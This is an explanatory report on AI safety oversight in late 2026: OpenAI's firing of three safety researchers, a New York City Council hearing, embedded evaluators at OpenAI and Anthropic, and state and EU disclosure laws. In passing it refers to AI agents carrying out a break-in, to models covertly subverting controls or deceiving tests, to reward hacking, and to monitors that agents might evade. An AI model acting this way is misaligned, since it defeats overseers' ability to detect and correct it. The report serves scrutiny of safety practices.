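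They knew OpenAI's testing well. Tomek Korbak had studied why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become less revealing, and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni worked on tests for misalignment and had helped found Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

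### Three dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the company was investigating the leak within weeks. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats on the encrypted app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the outside report on the break-in. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

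OpenAI apparently gave each researcher a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but did not say which messages it meant and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job, and according to the letter, he tried to follow OpenAI's rules for such an investigation as they stood, while the company was still developing them as he worked.

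Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He had been seeking an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it before sharing it.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting work. She said she had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, but the IT department had failed to act. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it within minutes.

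All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

In its reply of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokesperson told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, which leaves unclear what it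 did object to.

OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and generally kept employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right, because neither has published the messages or the findings of the investigation. OpenAI can't show what the deleted messages contained, nor can the researchers show that they were harmless. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so using them is weak evidence of a leak. But an employer has good reason to want a lasting record of what its staff tell outside investigators.

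The dispute over whether the policies were clear would be easier to settle, because OpenAI could publish the rules on outside contacts that applied in August without revealing anything about the three individuals.

In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

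### The three recommendations

The first recommendation concerned Sam Altman's promise, made on 12 September, to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or narrow what METR could see. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, but former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

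The second recommendation was to preserve "monitorability", meaning how well people or software can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Current reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps. A model could be more capable if it did more of this reasoning internally, but evaluators would then have less to read. The researchers wanted OpenAI and its competitors to avoid developments that further reduce monitorability while these companies rely on it for safety.

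Embedded evaluators would also be much less useful if models' reasoning were no longer readable. Both METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face investigation drew on that reasoning. An evaluator working inside OpenAI with full access to its logs could still miss a model's motives if the model no longer wrote them down.

But a company that gives up a more capable design may fall behind one that doesn't, which is why Balesni had sought an agreement between companies. OpenAI said it agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This statement is weaker than what the researchers asked for, because OpenAI didn't say what it will do without such an agreement.

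The third recommendation was that OpenAI publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out how they may work with outside safety organisations. In its public reply, OpenAI said that many of its researchers already did this productively, but it set out no rules.

In a memo to staff on 7 October, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would say this whether or not it meant it, and suggested that clear rules on outside contacts would be an early test. Anthropic has at least a partial version of such rules. It tells employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model designs. Employees can therefore know in advance that a question about a test result is probably acceptable and a question about a model's design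 is not.

### The hearing in New York

Three days before the letter appeared, former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind testified before the New York City Council. The best known, Jacob Coxon, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times, reprinting a New York Times article, reported that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his fear that companies were developing models faster than they could control them. He told the Journal that METR's report on the break-in had shaken him. Because he worked for a competitor, he would have known much less about what the agents had done without it.

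Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He also said, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, that AI now writes most of the companies' code and staff no longer check it very carefully. Someone with access to review records could verify the claim about code, unlike his forecast.

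Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 open letter, testified that the companies were bad at detecting misaligned AI and getting worse. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took days to discover. OpenAI's own account confirms the delay, but showing that detection is getting worse would require comparing similar incidents over time.

Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. His most concrete complaint was about a Pentagon contract. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures for it, and that Google signed the contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. Turner also criticised Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body.

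#### The companies' answers

OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, and Anthropic sent the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Council Speaker Julie Menin said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, did not attend despite a subpoena.

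Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. KSAT reported that Menin called her answer "flippant at best". Menin concluded that none of the four companies could give a figure.

The companies had a reasonable excuse, because nobody has a reliable way to turn their test scores into a probability of catastrophe. The former employees' figures were personal judgements too. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had recently put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. That is a different event from the ones Coxon and Turner described, so an average of the three numbers would mean very little.

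Dwyer also said OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that it can keep the model under human control, a standard that an outsider could check. The council would have learned more from seeing that case for GPT-6 Astra than from a percentage. Menin could have asked for it, including how often OpenAI's monitors miss misbehaviour and who outside the company had examined the evidence.

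Dugan reported that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta supported third-party evaluators, among other safeguards. Google's Alice Friend supported a comprehensive federal framework. The council was considering ten bills, including one that would require outside validation of some AI systems before their use in the city.

### Better testing and slower development

Coxon mainly called for slowing the development of the most advanced models. He said a "kill switch" to shut down rogue systems, which the council had also proposed, might help in the short term but probably wouldn't be enough in the long term, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Kokotajlo asked for both more transparency and a slowdown. The October letter is mostly about scrutiny, although its recommendation on monitorability would also restrict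 which models a company may build.

These demands need separate answers. OpenAI could publish every test result and admit any number of evaluators while developing models as fast as before, or halt development for a year without disclosing more about its tests. A critic who believes nobody can control the next generation of models won't be satisfied by a better system card, while someone who only distrusts the test results may see no need to slow down.

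Still, a slowdown would depend on good tests. In July, Wang and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies, including 394 people at OpenAI, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. The petition calls for a slower pace so that safety research can catch up. Somebody would have to decide when it had caught up, and a company that wanted to resume would have an interest in saying that it had. Signatories therefore have reason to care who runs the tests and sets the pass mark.

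The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced in September, has goals closer to those of the letter. It wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Those commitments include the tests that companies promise in their safety frameworks. There were complaints in 2025 that OpenAI's safety procedures were too compartmentalised for staff to follow, so a group with members in several teams could also notice a missing test that no single employee would.

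### Whether dismissals deter disclosure

Wang warned that employees might become too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak said colleagues had told the three researchers that they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Korbak's account is the most direct evidence of deterrence, but it is secondhand and comes from someone in dispute with the company. thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, but they may also have lacked the facts or thought OpenAI was right.

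Deterrence is hard to measure because people who decide not to speak leave no record. Repeated anonymous surveys of OpenAI's staff would be better evidence than statements from either side.

OpenAI's history offers some support for the claim. In April 2024, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared nothing confidential, according to thezvi's summary, and that OpenAI told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security. Two months after the dismissals, every current OpenAI employee who signed the open letter did so anonymously. That August, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish research on AI's risks, as Fortune (2024) reported. He was describing a general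 change in culture and did not attribute it to the two dismissals.

Despite those dismissals, OpenAI employees were criticising the company under their own names by 2026. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what it did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Such public criticism gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent, although all three of the people it dismissed had recently expressed alarm in public.

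The new dismissals may discourage employees from talking privately to evaluators more than from criticizing the company in public. OpenAI said it objected to how the three handled information, so an employee might still feel safe posting that AI is dangerous but hesitate to tell METR that a test went badly. Losing that private contact would matter more for safety testing, because evaluators need specific facts that they can't get from public posts.

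This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke will tend to avoid anything similar, including contacts that the company permits. OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons not to explain individual cases, as thezvi acknowledged, but it could still explain the rules.

House Democrats also wrote in their letter, citing the New York Times, that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, an outside evaluator who had heard the same warning could have pressed the company to act.

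#### What OpenAI may reasonably keep secret

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, which are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. The threat is real. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company that can't trust its staff with secrets will also be less willing to give outside evaluators deep access.

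Secrecy about designs can also serve safety. The three researchers said the leak to The Information had undermined their work on limits between companies. Pachocki worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor, and news that a competitor has such a design could encourage that race.

A model's design partly determines how well anyone can monitor it. An employee may be unable to explain why a safeguard is getting weaker without mentioning the design, so a complete ban on discussing designs would keep evaluators from learning about some of the most serious problems. OpenAI could let employees discuss designs with a few named evaluators through an approved channel that keeps a record. The evaluators could then publish how much the safeguard had weakened and leave out the technical cause.

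Existing protections may not cover this kind of contact. When the council asked about the dismissals, Dwyer said she had not been involved, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation for reporting safety concerns. Korbak and Balesni were mostly collaborating with outsiders as part of their work, which is different from filing a report. One of the council's bills would give whistleblowers a share of any fine an AI company pays for a violation they report. That might encourage someone with evidence of a violation to report it, but like ordinary whistleblower law, it would do little for an employee whose complaint is about a lawful test.

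## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. By mid-November, METR had published its long assessment of Anthropic's research, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's agreements allow much less access than its chief executive had promised.

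### The argument for independent oversight

The argument has three premises: a developer gains from a favourable test result, outsiders can't see what the developer left out of its report, and a checker with access to the evidence and freedom to publish can correct both problems. Bank supervision is a useful comparison because governments have sent examiners into banks for more than a century.

The first premise doesn't assume dishonesty. A developer whose model stays below a threshold can release it sooner and with fewer safeguards, so its staff have a reason to accept an easy test or read a difficult result generously. OpenAI partly concedes this in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation" and blind spots. But a developer also has a lot to lose if its model causes a disaster, and OpenAI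 did classify Astra as Critical on mixed evidence. Banks face the same conflict. Bad loans can ruin a bank, but its managers may still value them too optimistically, so examiners check the loans directly.

A developer can withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report as well as by redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the risk report under review relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so readers had no independent opinion on the omission.

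An AI evaluator has only the access the developer agrees to give, unlike a bank examiner, who has a legal right to inspect the bank's records and question its officers. For an earlier review of Anthropic's work, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. These are good sources, but a reviewer who can't search the company's files may never learn that a more important document exists.

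The third premise is the weakest because access and freedom to publish conflict. An evaluator who sees more secrets will write a report that the developer has more reason to censor, as happened with METR's November report on Anthropic. The example of bank supervision supports only the part about access. Regulators normally keep examination reports confidential, and they don't need publicity because they can order a bank to change its practices. Evaluators at AI companies can't order changes, so what they may publish matters much more.

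A bank also can't pick its examiner. An AI developer usually can, and it can decline to invite the same evaluator again.

### OpenAI's publication terms in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. Under the main excerpt, a tester could use its work for research and non-commercial publication only if OpenAI had first reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI said it reviewed texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit the company's grounds for refusal.

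The definition of confidential information covered unreleased models, everything they produced, and any work a tester created by using them. A model counted as unreleased if the public could not use it on the proposed publication date, so a tester's results could stop being confidential on this ground once the model came out. Results about a model that OpenAI never released, such as the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in, would stay confidential.

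Under the terms in another excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. Two years is too long to keep a warning about a model confidential when its developer may replace the model within months.

The contract terms were also confidential, so before OpenAI published the excerpts, a tester might have needed permission to tell readers that the company had approved its report. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the terms, and it pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after OpenAI had reviewed them. But a list of approved reports doesn't show what the testers removed, or decided not to write, to get approval.

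OpenAI gave these testers more access than a customer would get. Some received early models, models with fewer safeguards, or direct access to the models' written reasoning. But they still worked mostly with the model itself, and could measure its behavior without seeing how OpenAI's staff had tested it or what those staff had argued about.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards controlling the pace of AI development, and committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day.

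The promised "employee-like" access is vague, because employees of the same company can have very different access. METR gave a more useful definition in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR said evaluators who run their own experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

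*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, appeared nine days after the pledges. It recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. A short visit can't replace continuous assessment if the developer changes its monitoring or training methods the following month.

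OpenAI set out its own plans on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases at every stage from training to public release. They would check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI also wanted people with partial knowledge of how the system works inside ("grey box" access) to test its safeguards. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

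The programme was ambitious, because an evaluator that could check whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case would be auditing the company's conduct as well as its model. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of the month that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators got too little access or too few resources, or if the companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight in decisions.

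In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI announced its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### What each evaluator examines

Two of the arrangements below began before the pledges. They are included because they tested some of the same working methods.

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | What it examines |
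|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks from 21 July | The system that monitors AI agents inside the company |
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks from 12 August | How much faster AI research has become, and why |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind | Misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed |
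| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of how trained models behave |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of specialists in the inner workings of models | Unwanted behaviour during training, and how to correct it |

Apollo Research has the most fully described assignment. It will try to confirm or refute four of OpenAI's claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests did not bring out such behaviour, that models did not attempt it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could disprove any of these claims, so they are better to audit than a general statement that the model is safe. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

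METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

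Transluce will judge OpenAI's tests instead of running a separate set. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will examine how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by a method the developer didn't intend). Readers of a system card can't check this themselves. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 and to learn how test results affect release decisions.

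Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Helping OpenAI correct a training run could make its models considerably safer, but it doesn't tell the public whether OpenAI did it well.

According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. The company's September document did include a question of this kind. An assessor could find the model well behaved or seriously flawed without learning whether staff had skipped a promised test or broken a rule.

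### What the evaluators can publish

The right to disclose redactions varies a great deal, even between arrangements at the same company.

| Arrangement | The developer's control | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Written approval before any publication | Only in a text that OpenAI approves |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July 2026 | May redact sensitive information | No |
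| METR at Anthropic, August 2026 | May redact information that is not already public | Yes, and whether findings depend on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | May request redactions of confidential information | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the July pilot. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to some of its technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and lent them computers that stayed in the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's AI monitoring system.

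OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, and said they expected more transparency in future. It is sensible to only summarise weaknesses that an AI agent might exploit, but telling readers that something has been left out would rarely help an attacker.

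Apollo Research got better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. Readers might still see a conclusion without the evidence and have to trust Apollo Research's judgement. That is better than having to trust OpenAI's, since Apollo Research has much less to gain from a favourable result.

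The restriction on Transluce is more serious. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models. Outsiders have no other way to learn about those models, and monitoring them is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company. Developers have reason to hide how an unreleased model works, but they could let an evaluator report that their tests had missed deception, since that wouldn't reveal the model's design.

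Some delay before publication is reasonable too. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which an attacker could exploit and a developer could fix, from flaws in a model's behaviour. Transluce informs the developer first mainly when it finds a security vulnerability. This distinction could usefully limit the fixing period OpenAI wants. The company should have time to repair a flaw if publishing it would help criminals, but users may need to know at once if a test was badly designed.

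### Talking to staff

The agreements are weakest on informal contact with employees. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff the team may speak to. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI disputes.)

Apollo Research's assessors may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who thought only two of the four organisations could really talk to staff. Von Arx also said that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

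Staff messages would be valuable to evaluators because people write them before they know how a test or an incident will turn out. If a researcher wrote "we need another week" and a manager replied that the launch could not wait, an evaluator could see a dispute that the final report left out. Reading the messages would also expose personal matters and plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could address much of that concern by limiting evaluators to the channels where staff discuss safety tests.

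Even when an employee talks, Apollo Research can publish what it hears only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could mislead people. But suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that the company cut a planned biology test from four weeks to four days. To confirm this, the evaluator would have to tell OpenAI about the claim. Few people may have known about the cut, so asking could expose the engineer, who might prefer to say nothing. An independent record, such as a dated test plan, would protect the source much better, so access to people works best when combined with access to documents.

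All three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn criticised these terms. According to thezvi, they argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to, and saw it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

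Balesni's account carries some weight because he was there, though he is in a dispute with OpenAI. He also helped found Apollo Research, so he was criticising terms that his former organisation had accepted. The dismissals make the restrictions worse in practice, because employees already wary of outside contacts are likely to avoid an evaluator who must report the conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Embedded work has no agreed standard, but independent testing in general has a minimum one, AEF-1, which requires evaluators, for example, to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. OpenAI could give a larger group of staff permission to talk to assessors before an industry standard exists, as Anthropic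 has already done for METR.

### Cybersecurity and biology

For its four new assignments, OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and with safeguards during training and internal use. None of them tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI's September plan was broader: assessors would also test whether its safeguards prevent uplift in cybersecurity and biology.

There are good reasons to start there. GovAI also put alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' security controls and permissions first. An outside tester can measure a model's knowledge of virology by asking it questions, but needs some access to a company's internal systems to find out how the model behaves in them. The July break-in also made that behaviour the more urgent subject.

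Other organisations still test OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities from outside. Irregular tests hacking and SecureBio tests biology. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had by then evaluated the company's models in both fields for more than a year. CAISI also examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its customers. It found two new vulnerabilities that it first thought an attacker could not exploit. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack on the AI agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI had given CAISI early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built. A shorter evaluation might have ended with CAISI still thinking the vulnerabilities could not be exploited.

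OpenAI has also asked biology experts to try their own complete scenarios on models that don't refuse. The experts then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. This gives OpenAI a second opinion on the danger, but it doesn't show whether the company ran its own biology tests properly.

An embedded evaluator could check several things that outside testers can't. It could use a document's history to find out in an afternoon whether OpenAI set its limits for Astra's biological design tests before seeing the scores. It could also count the days staff spent on elicitation, read a sample of the answers that OpenAI scored as refusals, and compare the first draft of a system card with the published one. None of this would require publishing a dangerous question or a working attack.

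### The main objections

#### Trade secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators could carry valuable information to a competitor. The risk is real because the same organisation may work at several companies, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even without stealing a file, an evaluator who learns at one company that a training method works could help another by asking the right question there.

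Working on site can reduce part of this risk. The July evaluators used OpenAI's computers under supervision, and GovAI argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper access under stronger security controls. OpenAI's November protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually limit what people may do for a time after an assignment, though people may still remember ideas they learned there.

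Bank examiners also see the secrets of competing firms, and banks have to accept this. But examiners are public officials with legal duties of confidentiality, and what they learn about a bank's loans is probably less valuable to a rival than a method that doubles the pace of AI research. AI developers therefore have a stronger case than banks for restricting publication. They have less reason to withhold information from evaluators than from the public, because an evaluator can use it to judge whether the company's conclusion is sound without disclosing it.

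The objection could also justify withholding too much if a company decides for itself what is secret. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property, and nearly anything inside an AI company could fit one of these grounds. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for disputes, which would be more credible if a neutral expert could see the disputed material.

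#### Funding and commercial ties

Outside evaluators may depend on the companies they examine. In 2025, OpenAI offered all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models. It said the compensation never depended on the results, and some assessors declined it. METR accepts free use of models but no money.

An evaluator on a fixed payment does not earn more for a favorable finding, but it may still want the next contract. National banks in the United States pay fees to the regulator that examines them, so payment by the examined company does not necessarily undermine independence. The regulator keeps its right to examine a bank even after it reaches an unwelcome conclusion. AI developers could get closer to this arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body choose the evaluator.

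Refusing money doesn't remove the need for access, which had already influenced some of METR's choices in its report on four companies.

Some of the new assessors also have products. Apollo Research has a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Transluce has Docent, which analyses the behaviour of AI agents. AI developers are obvious potential customers for both. Building such tools gives evaluators skills they need, so banning assessors from having products could leave fewer competent evaluators. If assessors published the value of any sales to the company under review, readers could judge the conflict of interest.

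Goodfire's position is the most delicate. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire would still find it hard to audit a possible buyer impartially, which is another reason to regard its work as technical help.

#### Too few people

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days and relied heavily on AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Apollo Research's team of six has four months, a large improvement, but in that time it has to assess training, tests, internal use and monitoring.

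A small team can still check a narrow claim. Suppose an evaluator reads 300 randomly chosen records of an agent's work and finds no misbehaviour. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the evaluator could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need to read about 30,000 records.

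A sample of records cannot prove OpenAI's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A company may run agents so often that even a rate of 1 in 10,000 means many incidents, and one of them could be serious. Automated searches can cover more records, but somebody has to check that the software detects the behaviour and that agents have not falsified the records.

OpenAI's answer is to divide the work among several organisations according to their expertise. This makes good use of scarce people, but they can miss a problem that no single assignment covers. The July break-in involved training, agents' motives, network security and the decisions of on-call staff, and an assessor allowed to examine only one of these could miss how they combined. Longer assignments would also help, because evaluators would spend less of each visit learning how the company's systems work.

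#### Publicity without power

A company can carry on even after an embedded evaluator finds and reports a serious problem. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses from the July pilot that affected safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this. A bank regulator could order the repair and send an examiner back to inspect it.

Publicity puts some pressure on labs because customers, investors, employees and lawmakers can react to a bad report. OpenAI changed its disclosure practice after outsiders revealed its agents' posts on the German wiki. But this pressure depends on people noticing and understanding the problem. A technical finding may attract little attention if its most important evidence has been removed, and the company can still advertise that independent experts examined its models.

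Developers could give outside evaluators' findings more weight without giving them the final decision. When outside reviewers assessed OpenAI's dangerous-capability experiments for gpt-oss in 2025, the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. It could do this for every embedded assessment and let the evaluator return to test the fixes. GovAI wants a clear escalation procedure for problems that can't wait for a report. An evaluator could then take a warning to the company's board or an agreed public authority, even if the managers responsible for the launch disagreed.

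## Laws and lawsuits on disclosure and audit

Embedded evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, and either company could let those agreements lapse. But laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require some disclosure. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require annual audits starting a year later, which no US state has done before.

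| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (frameworks and audits 2028) | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
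| Regulator only | Risk from internal use, and serious incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model report, and serious incidents |
| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation in most cases |
| Protected staff | Safety staff, plus general law | General law only | Safety staff, plus general law | Workers who learn of a breach through their job |
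| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

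### A framework, and a report for each model

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented it as a blueprint for other states while no comprehensive federal framework existed.

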